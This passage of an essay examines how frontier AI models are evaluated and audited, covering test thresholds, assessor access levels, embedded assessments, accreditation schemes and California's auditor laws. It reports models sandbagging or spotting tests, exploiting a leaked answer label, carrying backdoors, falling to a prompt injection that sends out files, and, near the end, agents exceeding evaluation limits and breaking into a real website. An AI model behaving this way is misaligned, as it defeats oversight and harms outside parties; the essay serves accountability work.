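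The thresholds rest partly on opinion. OpenAI chose the figure for some newer biology tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting one is difficult. Companies also set different thresholds, so a model could cross one company's and not another's. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, one question is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own development. Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates to its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, but a developer could also change a threshold when its next model is nearly ready, whereas an e-bike company cannot rewrite UL 2849.

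*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve developers' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and most kept wide discretion over major decisions such as pausing development.

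These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and some frameworks have changed since. The comparison is also demanding, because nuclear regulators had decades to develop their methods. But a framework that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so immature science does not explain all of the gap. The main obstacle for an outside assessor is the vague wording, because nobody can certify that a risk is "acceptable" unless someone has defined the term.

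Efforts to write shared standards have so far focused on how to test and report. *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, noted that results were hard to compare because capability evaluations lacked technical standards. OpenAI offers its playbook as a contribution to national and international standards. It wants every report to state the claim under test, what the tasks measure, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for misleading results, which would help a second assessor repeat the work. The playbook sets no score at which a model should stay off the market, and it comes from a company whose own models the evaluators would test.

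The AI Security Institute is more ambitious. It wants to describe the routes by which a model could cause serious harm, identify the abilities each route requires, and specify in advance which test results would exceed the threshold. Deciding in advance matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong reason to interpret a borderline score generously.

Even an agreed pass mark would be hard to keep useful. UL publishes its battery tests, and manufacturers can design for them without harm, because a pack built to survive overcharging is safer in the home. But an AI model trained on a test's questions may get better only at that test. Astra scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark, and OpenAI suspects that knowledge of old, published vulnerabilities inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one,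 and used that instead. Tests can also leak information about their answers. In a protein test that OpenAI is now retiring, some unfinished versions of the model used a label left in the software to work out how many correct answers each question had.

A standard for models would therefore have to keep some of its questions secret and replace them often. It could specify the risk, the difficulty, the minimum effort and the scoring rule, and leave a body to write new questions. Someone would then have to check that each new set was as hard as the last, perhaps by giving both to the same group of human experts and the same older models.

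### Testing the model or reviewing the developer's case

Since the tests have many weaknesses, an assessor might do better to examine the developer's procedures. The assessor could check whether the developer ran the tests its framework requires, whether anyone left out a bad result, and whether the safety staff could delay a launch. Procedures change more slowly than models, so this kind of audit is easier to standardise than model tests. It can also cover models the developer uses internally and never sells.

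A company can pass a process audit by following its procedures and still release a dangerous model. TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of the breast-implant maker PIP for years and never had an implant examined. An auditor who checks only for compliance would pass a developer whose procedures call for a weak test, as long as the developer ran that test correctly.

A third option is to review the developer's written safety argument, often called a safety case, which sets out why the company believes the risk is acceptable. Anthropic uses this approach in part of its August report to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Its claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the known problems would do little harm. It then lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising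 tests more often than the company believes. A reviewer can look for the weakest claim and ask what happens if it is false.

This format can combine evidence that no single test score captures, and it exposes assumptions that a score would hide. But the developer writes the argument and chooses what to include. Many of the claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", and competent reviewers could disagree about them with no measurement to show who is right. Approval would then resemble the FDA's judgement on a pacemaker more than a laboratory's test of a battery, and it would need reviewers with enough expertise and authority to reject a well-written case.

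An assessor can repeat the developer's tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or review the reasoning from the results to the decision. The Frontier Model Forum treats these as complementary checks. Repeating a test can expose mistakes in how the developer ran it that a review of the design would miss. But an assessor would have to review the design to find that a biology test measures textbook knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. Because full replication is expensive, the Forum says assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

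Direct testing deserves the most weight where it can give a firm answer. One verified success proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failed test doesn't prove the ability is absent, because a better harness or a larger budget might bring it out. Regulators could therefore use test scores as triggers fairly soon, requiring stronger safeguards and a closer review for any model above a set score in virology. The decision to allow a release would have to rest on the developer's written argument, with the assessor choosing which of its claims to test. If the developer argued that its model could not help with virology, a score like Astra's would refute that. If the developer relied on safeguards instead, the assessor would try to break them, which takes deeper access to the model than an ordinary customer has.

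## The access and time an AI assessor needs

A laboratory can buy an e-bike from a shop and set fire to its battery without asking the maker. An unreleased AI model exists only on the developer's computers, so an assessor can examine only what the developer provides access to, for as long as the developer allows.

### What each form of access reveals

Suppose a model correctly answers only 5% of a set of questions about making a dangerous virus. It may lack the knowledge, refuse to share it, or be deliberately underperforming because it has recognised that it is being tested. A filter may also have blocked some answers before they reached the assessor.

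An assessor with ordinary query access sends prompts and reads the replies. The replies can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but they often can't show which of these explanations accounts for a low score. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this "black-box" access and points out that there are far too many possible prompts for an assessor to cover.

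Developers can also let the assessor switch off the filters, or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model that has not learned to refuse. If that version scores 60%, the model has the knowledge and the public depends on the safeguards. For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final model and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026).

OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw reasoning traces, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. A trace may show that a model found the right answer and withheld it, or that it identified the task as a possible test. The trace is not a complete record, because a model can act on something it never writes down.

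Some forms of access make measurements more precise. A model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, but an ordinary query shows only the token it picks. Suppose it would choose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question 2% of the time. An assessor who asks n times can estimate that rate p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, an estimate from 100 attempts has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and there is a 13% chance of seeing no correct answers. An assessor who can read the model's output probabilities gets the 2% from a single query. This access saves fewer queries if the model reasons at length before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning and the assessor still needs several runs.

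Fine-tuning means training the model further on the assessor's own data. It shows what the model could do if someone retrained it, which matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or sell fine-tuning as a service. It can also reveal knowledge that the model didn't show in earlier tests. If a few hundred examples raise its score from 5% to 60%, the model probably contained most of the answers already, but if the gain takes a very large amount of training, the knowledge may have come from the assessor's data.

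Activations are the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. An assessor can look for patterns in them that accompany deception, or change them and see whether the model behaves differently. This can help investigate a model that deliberately underperforms without revealing this in its reasoning. With full access to the internals, the assessor can also calculate which small changes to a prompt would most weaken a refusal, instead of searching by trial and error. Charnock and colleagues call this "white-box" access. Researchers have used it successfully on models with published weights, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model.

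Documents help an assessor interpret test results. A low virology score is more believable if the developer removed virology papers from the training data, and less believable if the developer's own staff got a much higher score from the same model. METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Its access included five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

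An assessor needs access to staff and logs to check whether the company follows its documents. A release checklist may require the safety team's approval, but the assessor can learn that the approval came after the launch only from a dated log or an honest employee. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR asked whether AI agents inside developers had the means, motive and opportunity to run without human knowledge or permission. Tests of the models can provide evidence of means and motive, but opportunity depends on the company's monitoring and security, which an assessor cannot examine by sending prompts.

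One form of access rarely replaces another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. An assessor who has the whole training dataset but can only query the model may still find the backdoor very hard to detect.

### Access levels and the EU's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits developers that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to a standard in the code. Each level includes everything in the one before.

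| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, versions without safeguards, versions from earlier in training, raw reasoning | Topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests, details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Settings and tools, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
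| AL3 | Activations, full access to the filters, fine-tuning towards any objective | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for large jumps in ability. AL3 might suit a large jump when the decision to release the model depends on the evaluation. Release depends on the evaluation under pre-market approval, so a regime that followed this advice would often need AL3, the level of access that outside evaluators have used least.

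The match with the code is the researchers' interpretation, and they warn that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" may not be enough to comply. The code defines best practice partly by what developers accept among themselves, so if every developer gave assessors less, developers could argue that the minimum had fallen. The 20 business days are a firmer requirement because the code itself calls that period appropriate for most risks and methods.

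Papers also define the levels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts raw reasoning traces in AL2 instead of AL1. A developer that promised "AL1 access" could therefore share or withhold the traces, depending on which paper it followed. A contract or law would be clearer if it listed the items the assessor must receive.

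### What an auditor could conclude

Access levels describe what an assessor receives, while the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much confidence others can have in the assessor's conclusion. An assessor who gets AL3 access for a week but has no time to use it can offer only limited assurance.

| Level | Length of audit | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
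|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
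| AAL-3, high | Several years | The auditor can see all major training runs, and computing records rule out a hidden one above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and secure logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

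At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the developer says. The developer could supply a weaker model than the one it planned to sell, and the auditor might never know. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the two models match by comparing statistical patterns in their outputs, much as a certifier might buy an e-bike from a shop and compare it with the approved sample. The auditor also reads internal records and interviews staff in several departments.

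An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system or decision, and would watch major training runs and releases as they happened. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company is determined to cheat. Several separate teams would make surprise inspections and take hardware apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 for purposes such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

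They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year, with investment. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 but were very unsure. Their cost estimates are also rough, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest companies, since $1 million is 0.01% of $10 billion in revenue. The number of assessors is a tighter limit, because only a few hundred people do this work full-time.

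AAL-2 is probably the lowest level that could support approving a release. A regulator relying on AAL-1 would have to trust the developer about which model it had handed over, and a developer expecting a refusal has the strongest motive to mislead.

An auditor also needs a way to respond when a company refuses a request. Brundage and colleagues borrow one from financial auditing. If a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, with a fair process for settling disputes. This would give developers a reason to disclose what auditors ask for.

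### How long assessors have had

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collects the testing times that developers and assessors have published. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, but the entries quote the original reports. Many releases have no published figure, so the published times may not be typical.

| Model and release date | Assessor | Time |
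|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
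| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented assessment window among recent models. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, after 17 weekdays. The model was released on 7 August, 20 weekdays after METR first received it. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, six of them weekdays. An e-bike battery, by comparison, spends 10 to 12 weeks at the laboratory.

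Assessors with little time are largely limited to tests they already have. According to Charnock and colleagues, assessors with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but lack the time to design new tests, build suitable software around the model or repeat failed runs.

An assessor given too little time may not produce a formal assessment at all, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, but decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one on 5 February. Apollo was still short of time in September, when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

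Giving assessors more time has a drawback. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before they release it, so an assessor who starts 20 business days early may test something noticeably different from the final product. One remedy would be to build and debug the tests on an early version, then repeat the most important ones on the final version over several days. The developer would then have to freeze the model for those days instead of the whole month.

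### Theft, secrets and dangerous knowledge

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole product, rivals would like to know how the developer trained it, and a version without safeguards could help an attacker. Hurel and colleagues address these risks in their report for a taskforce convened by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The report, which Google supported, draws on three workshops and a set of consultations that together involved 39 experts.

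The taskforce rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. It rated reading a model's internals high for theft. The ability to change them carries the most risk overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Ordinary queries are among the safest kinds of access, but they still rate high for jailbreaks and medium for theft, since someone can collect a model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them.

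In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and someone published the weights on a file-sharing network. The obvious answer is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. An assessor can then send instructions through an interface and receive activations or test results without holding the model. The taskforce also suggests blocking exports, logging sessions and using secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator.

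These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who inferred details of a commercial model's architecture from its token probabilities. A developer could limit how many probabilities an assessor can read, but that would also limit the testing.

To protect trade secrets, the taskforce recommends sharing information only with those who need it, reviewing patterns of queries, and using contracts to forbid assessors from logging a model's answers to train a copy of it. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a separate "clean team" reads confidential files and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. An assessor that works for several developers could assign different people to each.

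Hazardous information needs stricter handling, because a report on how to defeat a safeguard also tells others how to do it. The taskforce would vet assessors, give them access according to their clearance, and require them to tell the developer about a dangerous ability within an agreed number of hours. Assessors would report weaknesses to the developer before publishing them, as security researchers often do with software flaws. The taskforce also wants accounts to expire automatically, so that a stolen password can't be used months after the assessment.

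The ratings are expert judgements, which the taskforce calls indicative, and many of its real-world examples come from settings other than third-party evaluation. The ratings and examples are good reasons to take precautions, but they do not show how often assessors leak secrets. Some controls can also weaken the assessment. For example, an assessor that has to justify every document request in advance cannot request documents it does not know exist.

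Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that hide the assessor's work from the developer and the model from the assessor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system on secure chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

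The taskforce says little about delays to a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, so that the two sides do not negotiate a new contract each time, and assigning a staff member to coordinate the assessor's requests. Both would save time before testing starts, but the tests would take just as long.

### Assessors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside assessors work within the developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of employees. Inspectors already work in a comparable way at banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this kind of work, so it stands to gain from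 the argument, but the point about timing is sound.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

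Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Syzov (2026), who quotes the terms in a Ukrainian news report, says the team has six members, company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

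Redaction can still keep important evidence out of a published assessment. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in early November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the categories in its October announcement. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

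That disclosure is valuable because readers know the published evidence is incomplete. They still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second assessor with the same access could check that judgement without making the secrets public. OpenAI had more control over METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve before publication.

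OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, including how well they capture deception and reward hacking.

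In Apollo's longer pilot, six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion. The criticism is fair when the programme is judged against that promise. Assessors in a narrow pilot can still answer a narrow question well, and Apollo's four months are far longer than the few days it has often had before a release. But the assessors cannot follow a problem outside the agreed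 scope.

The September paper by Charnock and colleagues recommends broader terms. Assessors would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. At a minimum, they would examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned with its intentions. They would work continuously, because a company's models and controls can change a great deal between yearly visits.

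Assessors would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the developer's response, and the developer would publish a plan for acting on the recommendations. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if that didn't resolve them.

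These terms would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, but embedding assessors in the company could also make them more dependent on its goodwill. A team that has spent a year there has more access to lose than one that tests a model for a week, and it may come to like the people it is assessing. Replacing part of the team each year would help limit that attachment while keeping some of what the team had learned.

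## Accreditation of AI assessors

Nobody yet accredits organisations to evaluate frontier models for severe risks. Three related kinds of accreditation do exist, and a buyer could easily mistake one for another.

| What the assessor does | Standard or scheme | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Audits how an organisation manages AI | ISO/IEC 42001, with ISO/IEC 42006 for the certifiers | The first UK accreditation dates from 2025 |
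| Tests generative AI applications | Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Five firms accredited in October 2026 |
| Tests the security of AI systems | CREST's Security Testing of AI | Four firms accredited by November 2026 |
| Evaluates frontier models for severe risks | None | None |

### Audits of management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation follows to develop or use AI responsibly. Certifiers audit organisations against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI.

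UKAS gave its first accreditation for this work to BSI, the British standards and certification company, after assessing the company against the general standard for certifiers of management systems. BSI also holds a Dutch accreditation, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025).

These are audits of procedures, so a certificate is weak evidence about what a developer's models can do.

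### Singapore's accreditation of application testers

Singapore's programme is open to companies that sell technical testing of generative AI applications. A typical job might be checking whether a bank's chatbot reveals customers' data. The AI Verify Foundation, which runs the programme, compares the tests a firm says it can perform with published guidelines, such as the Singapore government's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The foundation also considers the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore, according to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Firms must document their work and support their findings with evidence.

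The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Each is accredited for specific kinds of testing and has to renew its accreditation after a year, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

The foundation charges no fees, so it does not depend on applicants for income. But it may also introduce accredited firms to customers, which would promote the industry whose competence it judges.

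The AI Verify Foundation warns buyers that accreditation does not guarantee a safe product. A test covers an agreed list of risks at one point in time. If a bank replaced the model behind its chatbot a week after the test, or connected the chatbot to another company's payment system, the result would not cover the change.

### CREST's accreditation of security testers

CREST, a non-profit body that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched its Security Testing of AI standard in August 2026. Applicants must hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (trying to break into a client's systems with permission) or apply for it at the same time. Non-members can apply too, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

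CREST examines a firm's technical expertise, methods, tools, governance and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions. It puts as much weight on how a firm reaches its findings as on the findings themselves, according to Tarre (2026) in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*. Individual testers do not need a CREST qualification. CREST assesses their skills, experience and any qualifications they have, according to its *Our Accreditation Standards*.

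The standard covers the whole system around a model, including its data sources, memory, tools and connections to other software. This is sensible because many attacks exploit those connections. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email follows them and sends out confidential files. The client might fix this by limiting which files the assistant can open, without changing the model.

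The first four accredited firms are Capture The Bug, founded in New Zealand; Cyberis Reply and CyberLab, from the UK; and Swarmnetics, from Singapore (Salivio (2026), in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*). CREST has a separate accreditation for firms that use AI to do ordinary penetration testing, which ten firms had by early September (Poireault (2026), in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). This accreditation shows that a firm uses AI responsibly in its own work, but not that it can test a client's AI.

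Neither CREST's scheme nor Singapore's covers whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, hide its abilities from testers or undermine its developer's controls. The nine accredited firms do not include METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular, which test frontier models for such risks. Both schemes are also voluntary and mainly help businesses choose a supplier.

### Standards for the evaluations themselves

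An accreditation body for frontier evaluators would need a standard, and several groups are writing parts of one. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, has published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. It focuses more on the terms evaluators work under than on their skill.

NIST published draft practices in January 2026 for automated benchmark tests of language models, covering how to choose a test, run it and report the results. NIST also runs NVLAP, the accreditation programme for laboratories, so it has experience of turning a test method into something an assessor can check.

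Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI. The standard is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, has set up the Appia Foundation to turn general AI standards into criteria that an assessor can check. These projects could make evaluations more consistent, but someone would still have to check that evaluators follow the standards and do the work well.

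### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary state designation for expert assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of auditors.

In both laws, a "covered AI audit" is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of the controls in that framework would probably count, though a stand-alone test of a model's virology knowledge probably would not.

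Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop the requirements for IVOs by 1 January 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. Applicants must describe their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess the risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses.

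A developer may pay its IVO at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an IVO can still hope for repeat business. The criteria refer to AI systems "in operation", so it is unclear how much weight the agency will give to skill in testing models before release.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance or funding. It may redact sensitive material but must keep the unredacted original for five years.

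SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO or pass an audit before developing or releasing a model. An audit may still help a developer in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on the register may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit, and the same agency must set up the register by that date (full text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor must list the California laws under which it works and any accreditations it holds. It must also submit an operating procedure that refers to any standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information and gives each auditor a number to display in its advertising.

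Auditors do not have to pass a test of skill to register. They must assign competent staff and follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. The law has the agency investigate reported violations but does not provide for routine inspections. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

The independence rules are more specific:

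- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a system it helped to design or run.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the developer's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The enacted rule applies only while the person is working on the audit, so an auditor could join the developer the following month.

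Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Those standards are strict about conflicts of interest, but they were not written with AI in mind.

Every audit report must describe the limits of the audit, including important gaps in the auditor's access. The report would therefore show if a developer had withheld its best model or its internal test results. But the auditor has to give the report only to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

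### The dispute over a state system

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 in a letter two weeks before the signing. It called the bill premature because California has no general requirement for private AI audits and has not decided which uses of AI need them. It also feared that California's criteria would diverge from international standards, so companies would face different rules in different places. An ISO/IEC committee has already published more than 20 standards on AI. The alliance added that the clause on lawsuits could push companies into buying audits that are supposed to be voluntary.

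SB 813 partly addresses fragmentation by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept reports prepared for similar requirements if they meet California's. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI, itself a member of the alliance, supported both laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Newsom also called for national rules. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about what a state should do while it waits for national rules.

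Starting to identify competent auditors now, rather than waiting until audits are compulsory, could prevent a shortage like the EU's shortage of medical-device assessors. Illinois has already made annual audits compulsory for large frontier developers, and an analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". The argument that the law is premature is therefore not very convincing.

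The Business Software Alliance makes the better point that SB 813 does not require an IVO to have minimum experience, independently validated methods or accreditation under a recognised system. The agency could add all three to its criteria, so the value of the designation will depend largely on what it decides by 2028.

### Laboratory requirements applied to frontier evaluators

If California's agency borrowed its criteria from laboratory accreditation, a frontier evaluator could already meet some of them.

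Accreditation could define the scope of an AI assessor's work. "Multiple-choice tests of virology troubleshooting on models without safeguards" is about as precise as an entry in a battery laboratory's list of tests. "Evaluation of catastrophic risk" is far too broad, because a team that is excellent at testing models' hacking abilities may know nothing about viruses.

Validated methods would be the hardest requirement to meet, because nobody has established what score on a virology test means a model would help someone make a weapon. Human uplift studies could provide some of the missing evidence, but developers may have released a stronger model by the time a study ends. For now, an accreditation body could validate tests only for narrow claims.

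Competence is easier to check. An evaluator can document its staff's training and experience, but its skill at elicitation matters more, and proficiency testing could measure that. Such testing would be easier for AI models than for batteries in one respect, because every evaluator can test an identical copy of a model. An organiser could train a model to hide certain abilities and count how many each evaluator finds. The model would need many hidden abilities for the test to separate skill from luck. With only ten, an evaluator that has a 50% chance of finding each one would find seven or more about one time in six.

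A fixed test can be repeated if the evaluator records the exact setup. Open-ended red-teaming is harder to repeat because a second team will try different attacks. An accreditation body could instead require the findings to be repeatable. If one team finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard, another team should be able to use the same prompt and succeed about as often. Repeating a fixed test or a red-team finding requires the developer to keep the tested version available, which an evaluator cannot guarantee.

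Many evaluators could meet formal impartiality rules, such as a ban on ownership by a developer, but their dependence on developers for access to their models is harder to remove. A legal right of access would solve much of that problem, as would having someone other than the developer assign the evaluator.

No accreditation body regularly reassesses the work of frontier AI evaluators. Such a body would have to watch evaluations in progress, so developers would need to admit its staff as well as the evaluator's, with the same precautions against leaks. Reassessment would also have to be frequent because the field changes fast, so Singapore's one-year accreditation suits it better than OSHA's initial five-year recognition of laboratories.

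### Containing the test

Battery laboratories need somewhere safe to burn batteries, and AI evaluators similarly need a contained environment, because they often switch off a model's safeguards and tell it to attack a simulated target. ISO/IEC 17025 mainly covers the validity of a laboratory's results, so an accreditation standard for AI evaluators would also need to require containment.

In July 2026, models reached real outside systems during evaluations by two organisations that test for OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) described both cases in August. The UK's AI Security Institute had given AI agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the rest of the internet. The institute found 19 events in which agents exceeded the intended limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol,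 and the others involved a different developer's models. GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services to look for a way into the simulated network.

The security company Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

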